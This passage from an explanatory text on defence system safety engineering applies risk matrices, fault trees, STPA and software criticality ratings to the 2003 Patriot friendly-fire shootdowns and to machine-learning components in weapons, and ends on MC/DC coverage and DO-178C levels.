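|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Likely to happen often | Happens continuously | High |
| Probable | Will happen several times | Will happen frequently | High |
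| Occasional | Likely to happen at some point | Will happen several times | High |
| Remote | Unlikely but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | Serious |
| Improbable | Safe to assume it may never happen | Unlikely but possible | Medium |

In the 2003 war, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition flights, or roughly one in 20,000. That is about 50 times the one-in-a-million rate below which a mishap generally counts as improbable. Two losses in a month suggest a rating of "Occasional" for the fleet, which makes the risk High. But most of the 62 batteries would probably never shoot down a friendly aircraft, which suggests "Remote" for a single battery and makes the risk only Serious. A High risk needs acceptance from a more senior official than a Serious one, so the choice between rating the fleet and rating a single battery could change who signs.

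Programs must document any numerical definitions they use, which at least makes such a choice visible. But nobody had these figures before the war, so engineers would have had to estimate the probability from tests, exercises and analysis of the causes.

### Fault trees

A *fault tree* works backwards from an unwanted event. Engineers write the event at the top, ask what would have to be true for it to happen, and join the answers with "and" or "or". They then do the same for each answer until they reach events they can prevent or assign a probability. A short tree for the air defence unit might look like this:

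The unit engages a friendly aircraft if **all** of these are true:

- A friendly aircraft is within range.
- The screen shows a threat, because the aircraft's path meets the criteria for a missile, **or** interference between radars has created a false track.
- Nothing marks the track as friendly. The encrypted IFF query gets no valid reply, **and** neither does the unencrypted one, **and** headquarters provides no identification.
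- A missile launches, because an operator authorizes it, **or** nobody stops an automatic engagement in time, **or** someone sets a launcher to ready while the system is in automatic mode.

If the bottom events are independent, engineers multiply their probabilities at each "and". At each "or" they can add the probabilities, as long as these are small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each kind of IFF fails on one flight in 100. If the failures are independent, both systems fail on one flight in 10,000. But if half of the encrypted system's failures are losses of power, and both systems share a power supply, both fail on about one flight in 200, which is 50 times as often. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, and a fault tree is a good way to look for one, because the same event appears on more than one branch.

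The battery that shot down the Tornado had neither the unencrypted codes nor the data link, so two of the three events under "nothing marks the track as friendly" had already occurred.

A fault tree can include design errors as well as broken parts. An engineer can write "the missile criteria are too broad" in a box as easily as "the transponder fails", but nothing in the method prompts the engineer to think of the design error. Fault trees also handle people and timing poorly. The engineer has to assign a probability to a box marked "operator authorizes launch", and that probability depends on what the operator sees, has learned and has time to check.

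### Failure modes and effects

*Failure modes and effects analysis* works in the opposite direction. Engineers start with each component, list the ways it can fail, and record the effect of each failure and how anyone would notice it.

One row for the Tornado might have read: transponder power supply; loses power; aircraft stops answering IFF queries; no cockpit warning. British investigators identified this failure after the accident, but an engineer with the circuit diagram could have found it beforehand. The method is good at exposing such silent failures, but it is weak on combinations of failures and does not capture hazards from components that work as designed. The Patriot's missile criteria would have had no row unless someone had listed their unsuitability for that war as a failure.

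### Unsafe control actions

*Systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) comes from the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. It treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or a headquarters, gives commands based on its picture of the situation, and feedback updates that picture. An accident can happen when the picture is wrong, even if every part of the system works.

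Mutuel sets out four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure (who commands what, and what feedback comes back), look for unsafe control actions, and then work out why each one might occur. For the third step, they consider four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Applied to the air defence unit, with the events of 2003 in mind, these produce the following:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
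|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Headquarters does not send the battery its unencrypted IFF codes |
| Someone gives it when it causes a hazard | The crew authorizes a launch at a friendly aircraft that is descending with a dead transponder |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The battalion orders launchers to ready before the battery has left automatic mode |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The crew leaves automatic mode on while nobody is watching the screens |

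Engineers derive a constraint from each entry. From the third, for example, they might require that a launcher cannot become ready in automatic mode until someone has reviewed the current tracks. They then ask why the battalion would give an order that violates this constraint. The officer may think "ready" only means preparation, or may not know which mode the battery is in. A clearer command could address the first problem, and a better display could address the second.

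These examples and the fault tree benefit from hindsight. It is easy to find the order that led to the F/A-18 shootdown once Hawley has described it. STPA also resembles functional hazard analysis, in which engineers already ask about lost, wrong and badly timed functions. The main difference is that engineers using STPA ask those questions about crews and headquarters as well as equipment, and in a particular situation.

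There is little evidence that the method finds more hazards in practice. Mutuel's office tried it on the Army's future vertical lift programme, which covers new military aircraft and the drones they launch. The analysts found missing interfaces between systems and produced test cases that drew on several disciplines. The briefing does not say how many missing interfaces they found or compare the results with a conventional analysis of the same design. It also stresses that success depends on the team, which needs a facilitator and people who know operations, maintenance, engineering and training.

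### What the re-analysis of the Tornado loss adds

Investigators can apply the same ideas after an accident with CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP, Leveson's theory of accidents). McCarthy used it on the Tornado loss in a master's thesis that Leveson supervised. He drew a control structure with seven levels and units, from the two crews up to the joint headquarters in Qatar. For each, he asked what it should have prevented, what it did, and what its people believed at the time.

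Only one of the causes he lists is the failure of a component, and even that is presumed: the loss of power to the Tornado's transponder. The missing cockpit warning was a gap in the design. The other causes involved no breakdown. They include the broad missile criteria, the missing data link and IFF codes, and a landing procedure that took no account of the Patriot batteries. McCarthy adds some details:

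- Without the data link, the crew would have had to get the unencrypted IFF codes from elsewhere and type them in.
- The Tornado was making a combat landing, in which a pilot stays high and then dives towards the runway.
- The battalion could have sent narrower missile criteria over the voice relay, for the crew to enter by hand, but did not.
- The ground crew had tested only the encrypted IFF. No unit reported a lack of replies during the mission, although a British missile unit regularly checked departing aircraft.

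McCarthy also identifies a weakness in the checks. If a ground crew loads IFF codes and then tests the transponder with the same codes, the crew can tell that the equipment works but not that the codes are right. He recommends an independent check.

This is a useful way to organize the facts of an accident, but it doesn't prove that CAST finds causes other methods miss. The British board had already identified most of these causes. McCarthy worked from published reports, so he could not establish many new facts, and some of his explanations are guesses, such as his suggestion that the battalion may have believed IFF alone would be enough. His main addition is to show which headquarters could have stepped in and to ask why none did. A fairer test would have different teams apply STPA and fault trees to the same system before it entered service, then compare their lists with the accidents that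 followed.

### For and against fault-based methods

McCarthy summarizes Leveson's case against fault trees and other methods that explain accidents as chains of failures. A reliable system can still be unsafe, because its parts can interact dangerously while each does what its designers intended. Software may also reliably do the wrong thing. Investigators who follow a chain of events often stop when they reach an operator's mistake, although the design or training may have made that mistake likely. Probability estimates often treat events as independent when the same organizational problem has made several of them more likely. In the Tornado case, for example, the late delivery of one set of equipment removed the data link and probably also the IFF codes.

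But the Tornado case also supports the older methods, because a working transponder would have prevented the engagement. Failure modes and effects analysis is designed to find failures that remove a vital protection without warning. Fault trees can also represent shared causes, if engineers know about them. They can help engineers decide which hazards to fix first by giving a probability, however rough. STPA lists unsafe actions without estimating how likely each one is, so a program that used only STPA would need another way to place a hazard in the risk matrix.

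The Pentagon still uses failure analysis for newer systems. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) advises designers to minimize single failures that could cause a serious mishap, and failures that share a cause. It argues that backups matter more in an unmanned system because no human is aboard to catch a failure. Mutuel presents STPA as a supplement to existing methods. That seems right, since the presumed transponder fault and the unsuitable missile criteria contributed to the same accident, and failure analysis is better at finding the first while STPA is better at finding the second.

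### From causes to measures

Once engineers know the causes, they apply the order of preference described earlier. For the hazard "a friendly aircraft is engaged", the first choice, removing the hazard, is largely unavailable. McCarthy points out that keeping friendly aircraft out of the battery's range would achieve this, but the aircraft and the battery have to share the airspace to do their jobs.

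The next choice is to change the design so that a mishap is less likely, as narrowing the missile criteria to the threats known in Iraq would have done. Engineered devices come third. One could keep launchers from becoming ready at the wrong moment, and a second working form of IFF would also help. Warning devices, such as a light for a dead transponder, come fourth. Better routes and training to spot false alarms come last, although several recommendations after the accident were of this kind.

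Safety measures can create new hazards, and MIL-STD-882E requires engineers to check for them. For example, narrowing the missile criteria can reduce the risk of friendly fire, but if they are too narrow, the battery may ignore a real missile that the enemy was not known to have, leaving the crew exposed. Engineers have to analyse the fault trees for both errors together, because a change that appears to improve the friendly-fire tree could raise the probability of the top event in another.

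### What a learned component changes

*Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) applies the standard methods to a fictional system with several learned components. The Navy's weapon safety organization funded the work. Two robots must deliver dangerous packages to one person at the same moment. They walk most of the way by GPS, then use an image-recognition network to find the recipient. Handing a package to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap. Nagy and Sivapragasam call the network a "seeker", the usual term for the part of a missile that finds its target, so the robots presumably represent guided weapons.

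Some hazards would exist even without machine learning. If one robot arrives early, the recipient takes that package and leaves, and the second robot may then give its package to someone else. Both robots could be working correctly except for their timing. Other hazards come from the training. The developers planned to train the network mostly on artificial images of the recipient in profile, against artificial backgrounds, but the real street would contain people who looked similar to the recipient.

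The team found no gaps in functional hazard analysis as a way to identify which functions matter for safety. This makes sense because giving a package to the wrong person is equally bad whether a neural network or conventional code chose that person. The team added three columns to the usual table, where engineers record whether the function is learned, whether conventional code could do the job instead, and whether the function has to act without a check by a person or a simpler system. The second column in effect applies the order of preference, since leaving out a learned component is the surest way to avoid its hazards.

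Analyzing the subsystems in more detail required new questions. The team took a simple learned classifier from the robots' mission planner and asked what would happen if another system sent it corrupted data. They asked whether its training had included corrupted data, whether the developers could get enough examples, and whether those examples would resemble real corruption. They also asked where the training data came from and whether they matched the conditions of use. These are sensible questions, but the paper offers few answers. The system was fictional and still under construction, so nobody could compare the listed hazards with its behavior in use.

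#### Hazards in the training data

In conventional software, engineers look for hazards in the requirements, the code and the hardware. With a learned component they also have to examine the data. *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems* proposes separate analyses of the data, the model, the operating conditions, and how the component fits into the larger system. Devoid and Middendorf, who wrote the paper, work for a safety consultancy that developed the process. The paper describes the process but gives no results from using it on a real project.

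A misclassification is hard to place on a risk matrix, which rates hazards by severity and probability. It is not a mishap in itself, and its effect depends on what the rest of the system does with it. Its probability is also hard to estimate, because even a small change in operating conditions can greatly alter the success rate that developers measure in testing. A rate measured under clear desert skies may therefore be a poor guide to how the same network performs in a sandstorm.

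The Patriot's criteria show that a mismatch between design and operating conditions can happen without machine learning. But the remedy was simpler, because once engineers knew the criteria covered too many kinds of missile, they could in principle read the settings and narrow them. If a network had learned to recognize missiles from the same worldwide collection, they would have had to change the data, retrain the network and check that it had not become worse at something else.

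#### Confident errors

A common type of classifier gives each class a raw score and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose a network has only three classes, missile, jet and helicopter, and gives an object raw scores of 6, 1 and 0. The usual formula raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. For "missile" that gives 403 ÷ 407, or about 99%.

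The 99% means only that the score for "missile" was much higher than the other two, not that the object resembled the missiles in the training data. The network has to put a new type of drone into one of the three classes, and it may choose the wrong one with a high percentage. No part has failed, so failure modes and effects analysis may miss the problem. An engineer can add "network gives a wrong class a high percentage" to a fault tree, but usually has no sound basis for estimating its probability. STPA more naturally leads engineers to ask what the crew will do when the screen shows 99%, though it can't identify which objects the network will misclassify.

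The Department of Defense suggests setting confidence boundaries for a learned model, so that the system rejects any prediction outside them and refers the decision to a person. This should help when the network's confidence is low. It won't catch an error that the network makes with high confidence, unless designers separately measure whether the input is unfamiliar.

#### Functions without a complete specification

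All these methods require engineers to distinguish correct from incorrect behaviour. Engineers can still do this at a high level, because "do not classify a friendly aircraft as a missile" is a clear requirement for any system. It is harder at the next level down, where they would normally break that requirement into smaller ones and ask how each could go wrong. The 2021 guide acknowledges that a function learned from experience may have no software specification to verify.

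This is hard to avoid, Nagy and Sivapragasam explain, because developers use machine learning when they have only a sample of the cases that could arise. If they had data for every case, they would not need it, since conventional code could produce the right answer for each one. The hazard analysis has the same gap, because engineers can't list the cases that nobody thought to collect.

Mutuel reaches a similar conclusion about STPA. She says the method offers a way forward for AI systems whose use is flexible or uncertain, but not a complete solution. In her briefing, she does not report separately on how well it worked for a learned component.

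### The precepts for unmanned systems

The 2021 guide offers 36 *precepts*, or general safety rules, rather than a method for finding hazards. Nine are for program managers, 12 for operation and 15 for design. The guide updates the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), which describes precepts as goals that designers can meet in many ways. Programs should document any departure from a precept, and the official who accepts risk should review its effect.

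Several precepts apply to the air defence example, even though a Patriot battery has a crew. Designers should minimize the chance of firing on a friendly target, provide a way to abort, and let autonomous functions engage only targets that an authorized person has defined in advance. Another precept, on the unintended firing of weapons, includes the example of a defensive system that detects a false radar image while its firing circuit still has power. This closely resembles Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, in which a false track was already present when the launchers became ready. The guide recommends powering the firing circuit as late as possible.

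The precepts on learning are stricter. Operators should be able to switch learning off, and a system must not use newly learned behaviour in a way that affects safety until someone has validated it. These precepts address systems that keep changing in the field, but they do less for a network that learned something wrong during its original training and was frozen before delivery. The guide warns that testing may not reveal such biases, because the testers may not know to look for them.

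Engineers can use the precepts as a checklist of hazards that others have already met, but not to predict which unfamiliar aircraft a particular network will mistake for a missile. For that, the guide recommends a detailed functional hazard analysis before anyone adds AI to a system, so that engineers can, where practical, confine learned behaviour within fixed limits that they can verify. This should work well for a vehicle's speed or operating area, because engineers can write those limits down. It is much harder for telling an aircraft from a missile, where engineers use a network largely because they can't fully specify the difference.

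## Deciding how much scrutiny each software function gets

Once engineers have found the hazards in a weapon, they decide how closely to examine each software function that could contribute to them. A large system may run on millions of lines of code, too many to check with equal care.

Probability of failure helps engineers set priorities for hardware, but it is of little use here because software doesn't wear out. A coding fault is present from the day it is written and causes the same error whenever the triggering inputs arrive, so the failure rate depends on how people use the system. Patriot's broad missile criteria mattered far more in a war with 41,000 coalition flights than they would have on a test range with little air traffic. The Department of Defense adds that software is usually written for one application, so engineers can't use failure rates from older systems.

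Engineers rate the severity of a hazard and how much control the software has over it. These two ratings combine into a *software criticality index*, which determines the work required. The index does not measure risk, although the table used to derive it looks much like the risk matrix.

Engineers who draw a fault tree still need a number for the software. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities advise them to assume the software fails, by setting its probability of failure to one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a missile launches at a friendly aircraft only if the software misclassifies the aircraft and a separate interlock also fails, and that the interlock fails one time in 1,000. With the software's probability set to one, the chance of a launch is one in 1,000 for each aircraft. If the engineers had guessed that the software errs once in 10,000 cases, the result would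 have been one in 10 million, which is 10,000 times lower because of that guess. Setting the figure to one shows how much the design depends on the software being right, and isn't a forecast that the software will fail.

### The five control categories

| Category | Name | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | Controls potentially dangerous hardware, and nothing can reliably detect an error and step in before a mishap |
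| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to step in, or displays information on which an operator must act at once to prevent a mishap |
| 3 | Redundant fault tolerant | Issues a command that someone or something else must complete, or supplies safety-critical information for a decision, with several independent safeguards for each hazardous condition |
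| 4 | Influential | Supplies safety-related information for a decision, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap |
| 5 | No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies information that matters for safety |

The categories describe a function's place in the system, not the technology it uses, so a neural network and a page of ordinary code can belong in the same category. Complexity still matters to some extent, as the department's notes on category 1 mention parallel processors, multiple interfaces and safety-critical functions with tight time limits, all of which are common in air defence.

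### From category to required work

Engineers look up the index in this matrix:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Index 1 demands the most work. The set of tasks for each index is its *level of rigor*:

| Index | Minimum work | Risk if the work is not done |
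|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, plus in-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed the rating | None |

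The last column applies whether the contractor left a task unfinished or the contract never included it. The program manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a formal risk assessment for an official to accept, and must document the choice. A missing code review for an index 1 function therefore counts as a High risk even if the code has no defects.

### Three functions of one air defence system

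An air defence system might have an automatic mode, a classifier that advises an operator when the automatic mode is off, and a display that shows a backup generator's temperature.

In automatic mode, the software selects a track and launches a missile unless an operator stops it. An error could kill a friendly crew, so the severity is catastrophic. Category 1 seems to fit this function better than category 2. The contractor might argue for category 2 because the operator can abort the missile, but that category requires an independent safety mechanism with enough time to work. An operator who has ten seconds and sees only what the same software displays hardly meets that requirement. The choice doesn't affect the index, because a catastrophic function gets index 1 in either category.

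The classifier labels a track as a missile or an aircraft but can't launch anything; the operator decides whether to fire. The severity is still catastrophic, because the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities have engineers rate the consequence of a failure before they count any safeguards. The category depends on what other evidence the operator has, so the same code can fall into different categories. If the label on the screen is the only evidence and the operator must act on it immediately, category 2 fits best and the index is 1. If the operator also has working IFF, a second radar's track and an identification from headquarters, the classifier may qualify for category 3 and index 2.

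If the generator display reads too low, the crew may let the generator overheat and ruin $200,000 of parts, which is a marginal mishap. A separate thermal switch would shut the generator down, so nobody has to act on the display to prevent the damage. The display is therefore in category 4, with index 4.

| Function | Severity | Category | Index | Risk if tasks are not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
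| Automatic engagement | Catastrophic | 1 | 1 | High |
| Classifier, no other evidence | Catastrophic | 2 | 1 | High |
| Classifier, independent checks | Catastrophic | 3 | 2 | Serious |
| Generator temperature display | Marginal | 4 | 4 | Low |

Display software can also have index 1. If the software that draws the tracks put a missile symbol on a friendly aircraft, it would mislead the operator as badly as an error in the classifier would.

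### Adding an independent safeguard

To get automatic engagement down to index 2, the engineers must move it to category 3. The engagement software could then only request a launch, and something else, not necessarily a person, would have to complete the command. In the Joint Services guide, the "control entity" that oversees an unmanned system's functions may be a human, other software or logic built into a chip. One design would put a separate unit in the firing circuit, with its own power supply and program, which would close the circuit only if its own checks passed.

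The hard part is that category 3 requires redundant, independent mechanisms for *each* hazardous condition. The 2003 shootdowns suggest at least three conditions to cover:

- **A friendly aircraft with a working transponder.** The unit could block any launch at a track that gives a valid IFF reply.
- **A friendly aircraft with a dead transponder, like the Tornado.** The IFF block is useless here. The unit could instead refuse to fire at a track that matches a published return route.
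- **A false track caused by interference between radars.** This has no transponder and may not follow any route. The unit would need confirmation from a sensor that the interference does not affect.

Each condition also needs more than one mechanism, because category 3 requires redundancy. An IFF block by itself would make the system safer, but at best it would move the function from category 1 to category 2, which would not lower the index.

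If the engineers reach category 3, the standard no longer requires analysis of the engagement code, and the risk recorded for leaving required work undone falls from High to Serious. The severity stays catastrophic, because a missile that gets past the safeguards kills just as many people. The safeguards' software also needs a rating, but a short program with fixed rules is much easier to examine than the large one it restrains.

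### The Joint Services task table

"Analysis of design" could mean a week's work or a year's. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities specify the work in a long table that lists each task, who does it, which levels require it and what record it should produce. Some tasks are compulsory whatever the index, including the preliminary hazard analysis and the functional hazard analysis, because engineers need them to determine the index. More of the other tasks are required as the index becomes more demanding. The totals below are approximate and leave out the compulsory tasks.

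| Level | Examples of tasks that begin at this level | Total tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Trace each safety requirement to a hazard; test each small unit of code; have a safety engineer review every test case | 27 |
| 3 | Review the safety requirements for correctness and completeness; trace the code back to the design; run every statement at least once in testing | 37 |
| 2 | Separate highly rated functions from the rest; review the operator's screens; test with invalid and out-of-range inputs; check simulations against real hardware | 48 |
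| 1 | Walk through the safety-critical code in detail; inspect it for faults that could contribute to a hazard | 53 |

Level 1 adds only five tasks to those required at level 2, but they are laborious. Besides the walkthrough and the inspection, engineers follow each safety function through the software to confirm that every path ends as intended and that no unused code remains. They check that every variable and statement in the critical modules has a defined behaviour. They also write tests to meet a strict coverage measure called MC/DC, which requires showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

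Separating functions at level 2 can reduce retesting. When programmers update a safety function, the guide has them retest, at the same level, any other software that isn't isolated from it. Without the separation, a change to the launch logic could force the team to retest the generator display as rigorously as the launch logic.

Even at level 1, a review by someone other than the developer is required only if the customer asks for one. The customer and the developer can also agree to drop tasks. The guide recommends changing which levels a task applies to rather than its wording. For example, a program with a tight budget and schedule might review only the requirements whose failure could cause the two worst classes of mishap. The guide acknowledges that money and time may influence these decisions, but warns that this will probably increase risk.

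### The gap for learned components

Nagy and Sivapragasam, whose Navy-funded study of package-carrying robots tested the hazard analysis methods, found a more basic problem at this step. A function gets index 1 if it falls into category 1 or 2 and could cause a catastrophic mishap. They concluded that completing all the index 1 tasks would probably be impossible for a learned component that carries out such a function.

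The code-level tasks are a problem for neural networks. A reviewer can read and test every line of the routines that multiply and add a network's weights without learning whether the network can tell a jet from a missile. That depends on the weights, which reviewers cannot explain by walking through the code.

This isn't a ban, because under the rules for missing work the program records a High risk and asks a senior official to accept it. But the rating carries very little information, since an excellent network and a dreadful one would both get High for the same missing tasks. The official would need other evidence to judge which kind the program had.

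Nagy and Sivapragasam mainly recommend giving the learned component less authority. They suggest aiming for category 3, which brings a catastrophic function down to index 2 and removes the code-level tasks. If neither a person nor a simpler system can check the component's output, developers should record the technique's weaknesses, its expected success rate, and whether outsiders will review the data and confirm that rate.

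This is sound advice where a simple check exists, such as a fixed limit on where a vehicle may go. But a safeguard that checks an identification needs its own evidence about what the object is. Nagy and Sivapragasam acknowledge that in many applications the learned component is the only part of the system that examines the data. A second network trained on the same images would add little, since it might well make the same mistakes.

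Index 2 does not solve the whole problem, because it still requires analysis of the requirements, architecture and design. The study lists as an open question what such analysis would mean for a neural network that its developers only partly understand. Reducing the component's authority removes the most obviously impossible tasks, but those that remain may be only partly possible. The stronger reason to reduce its authority is that a good safeguard stops some errors from becoming mishaps, whether or not it reduces the paperwork.

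Nagy has also worked on replacement tasks. Green describes 14 tasks for AI functions, covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing. The more confidence a function needs, the more of them apply. The tasks consist of questions and considerations for the developers, so a program and its safety board still have to decide which answers are good enough.

### The Army's adapted risk assessment

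By August 2024, the Army's aviation and missile safety office had begun updating its software safety regulation to revise the rating process. In a webinar that month, Mutuel argued that the overall process can accommodate new technology but that its techniques and criteria have to change, including the criteria for judging how much control the software has and the method for setting the level of rigor.

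Mutuel sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. At level 1 the AI assists a human, either by extending what the person can do (1A) or by helping with decisions (1B). At level 2 the human and the AI work as a team, through cooperation (2A) or closer collaboration (2B). At level 3 the AI makes decisions or takes actions that people either can (3A) or cannot (3B) override. The office expects requests to release systems at every level except 3B.

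These levels don't map directly onto the control categories, although 3B looks like category 1, 3A like category 2 and the rest like lower categories. A target classifier that helps with decisions is at level 1B, near the bottom of the Army's scale, but it belongs in control category 2 if the operator has no other information to go on. The Army's levels describe the division of labour, while the control categories depend on whether anything independent can catch an error in time. A program that used the levels to set the categories could seriously underestimate how much scrutiny advisory software needs.

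Mutuel also lists points in an AI system's life that need safety attention. For example, engineers should look for hazards in the data, keep the training and testing of the model independent of each other, and limit pruning, the removal of parts of a network to make it smaller. She wants the risks of the equipment and the operation assessed together, which makes sense given how much the classifier's rating depended on the operator's other sources. But her briefing identifies what has to change without giving a new matrix or list of tasks, so a program manager with a neural network at index 1 would still not know what work would earn a rating lower than High.

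### Whether prescribed work is good evidence

A critic could say that this approach measures effort, not safety. An engineer can complete all 53 tasks and still not know how often the software will fail. The matrix sets no target failure rate for index 1 work, so nobody can check afterwards whether the work met one.

The more damaging objection is that the tasks are poorly suited to finding bad requirements. The Department of Defense says they give greater confidence that software will perform "as specified", but the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities name bad or missing requirements as the primary cause of software defects. The extra work at level 1 goes almost entirely into the code. Even a perfect walkthrough would probably have missed Patriot's unsuitable missile criteria.

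Defenders of the approach can reasonably reply that the department calls completed tasks a minimum, not proof of safety. It requires engineers to use the results in the risk assessment, and it relies on the hazard analysis to find the specific ways software could cause harm. The review of safety requirements, which might have caught the Patriot problem if the reviewers had known which missiles Iraq had, applies from level 3 upwards. A safety board can at least check whether someone inspected the code, whereas a claimed probability of failure, the obvious alternative, would often be a guess stated with false precision.

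Prescribed work therefore seems to be reasonable evidence against coding mistakes but weak evidence that the software suits the war it will be used in. It is less informative for a learned component, because reviewers learn least from the tasks that would normally give the most detailed evidence about the code.

Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) takes another approach. It wants developers of AI that could affect an aircraft's airworthiness to set performance targets for the conditions of use and to show, with a degree of confidence that matches the risk, that the AI meets them. Where AI replaces older software or a human decision, developers must consider whether the existing targets are still acceptable. Performance targets suit a neural network better than a code walkthrough does, because developers can measure how often the network is right. The difficulty then is getting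 test data that resemble the conditions of use closely enough for the measurement to be meaningful.

### The incentive to call software advisory

When people could die, severity is hard to dispute, but the control category is much more open to argument, and a lot of money can depend on it. If a program moves a catastrophic function from category 2 to category 4 by describing it as advice to an operator, the index goes from 1 to 3, about 16 of the 53 tasks are no longer required, and the risk recorded for missing work falls from High to Medium. A less senior official can then accept that risk, and the representative of the future users no longer has to agree formally.

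The contractor's safety engineers usually propose the rating, and a stricter rating means more work for the contractor. A working group that answers to the government customer reviews and approves it, but the customer is under pressure too. Nagy and Sivapragasam, in their table of interested parties, describe the program manager as pressed to meet the military requirement and willing to accept safety risk, and the soldier as assuming the system is safe. Hazard records are seldom public, so it is hard to know how often programs underrate their software.

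Learned components make it more tempting to lower a function's category. With conventional code, a program that gets index 1 can complete the required reviews, even if they are expensive. With a neural network, it may be unable to complete them at all, which leaves it with either a High risk or a lower category. The program can lower the category honestly, by adding a real safeguard, or dishonestly, by only changing the label, and both can produce the same entry in the hazard record.

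The definitions give a reviewer some help in telling category 3 from category 4. Category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term the Department of Defense reserves for the two milder classes of mishap. On a strict reading, software that helps someone decide whether to shoot down an aircraft can't be in category 4. Nagy and Sivapragasam read the rules this way and treat category 3 as the lowest available for such a function. But the department's matrix still has a box that combines category 4 with a catastrophic mishap, and a program short of time can use it.

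A reviewer can also ask what the operator would see if the software were wrong. With no IFF reply and no data link, the crew of the battery that shot down the Tornado had almost nothing independent to check its classifier against. "Influential" would therefore have been the wrong category for the classifier, even though the crew made the decision to fire, and however carefully they did their job. Whether operators can catch such errors even with better information is a separate question.

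Overrating is also a problem. If every function gets index 1, engineers spend time on the generator display that they could have spent on the launch logic. The program should instead have to name the independent safeguard that justifies each lower rating and show that the safeguard works.

A rating can also become too low without anyone deliberately understating it. The Pentagon's September 2026 software rules (DoW, 2026) promote software reuse to speed up delivery. A classifier that only informed an operator in its first system might send its output to an automatic launcher in its second, yet keep its old rating. The Department of Defense advises engineers to reassess every control category when older software joins a group of connected systems.

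## Verifying the software: conventional code and learned components

The level of rigor assigned to a piece of software determines which checks engineers make. For conventional code, these checks are old and well understood. Engineers link each requirement to the code and tests, read the code, analyse it with tools, run it, and measure how much of it the tests exercise.

### Tracing, reading and analysing code

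*Traceability* means keeping a record that links each requirement to the design, the lines of code that implement it and the tests that check it. For the requirement "the launcher shall not fire at a track that has given a valid friendly reply", an engineer should be able to follow the links to the function that looks for the reply, and to a test that sends a valid reply and confirms that the launcher does not fire. Reviewers also follow the links backwards, because code that doesn't trace to a requirement may be left over from an older version or may do something nobody asked for.

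In a *code review*, people other than the programmer read the code to look for mistakes, such as a function that matches an old IFF reply to a new track. In *static analysis*, a tool checks the code without running it to find faults such as division by zero or writing past the end of a block of memory. The strongest tools cover every possible value at once, so they can prove that a certain kind of error never happens, but they often raise false alarms.

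An earlier Patriot accident shows what ordinary tests can miss. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers after a Patriot battery failed to track it. Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, and the stored value was too small by about 0.000000095. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the error had grown to 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place. A short test would have run every line of code involved and found nothing wrong. A tool that tracks rounding errors could have caught the fault, as could a reviewer who asked how long crews would leave the battery on.

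### MC/DC and a firing interlock

*Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) measures how thoroughly a set of tests exercises the logic in a program. A *condition* is a single item that is true or false, and a *decision* combines conditions into one result. The tests achieve MC/DC if they show that changing each condition alone can change the result.

Suppose an interlock permits a launch under this rule:

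(the operator has authorized it **or** the system is in automatic mode) **and** no friendly reply has arrived

Four tests are enough:

| Test | Authorized | Automatic mode | No friendly reply | Correct result | Result with brackets missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | True | Launch | Launch |
| 2 | False | False | True | Hold | Hold |
| 3 | False | True | True | Launch | Launch |
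| 4 | True | False | False | Hold | **Launch** |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the authorization, tests 2 and 3 only in the mode, and tests 1 and 4 only in the reply. In each pair the correct result changes. Three conditions have only eight possible combinations, so MC/DC avoids few tests here. A decision with 20 independent conditions has about a million combinations, but 21 tests are often enough for MC/DC.

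The last column shows what happens if the programmer forgets the brackets. Many programming languages evaluate "and" before "or", so the computer would permit any launch that the operator had authorized, whatever the aircraft replied. Tests 1 and 2 alone satisfy two weaker coverage measures, because they run the whole rule and produce both possible results. The faulty code passes both of these tests but fails test 4.

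Full MC/DC coverage does not show that the code is complete, because engineers measure coverage against the code that exists. If the programmer had left out the check for a friendly reply, the decision would have only two conditions, and tests 1, 2 and 3 would achieve full coverage. Engineers would find the omission only by testing against the requirement, and that would not reveal an error in the requirement itself. This interlock permits a launch when no reply arrives, so it would pass every test in the table and still allow a launch at the Tornado with its dead transponder.

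### What DO-178C adds for aircraft

Civil aircraft software usually has to satisfy DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued the same text as ED-12C. Military programs often adopt it or adapt it. Engineers first assess how badly a failure of the software could affect the aircraft, and the answer sets the software's level:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Coverage required | Objectives |
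|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | MC/DC | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision comes out both ways | 69 |
| C | Major | Every statement runs | 62 |
| D | Minor | None | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | None | 0 |

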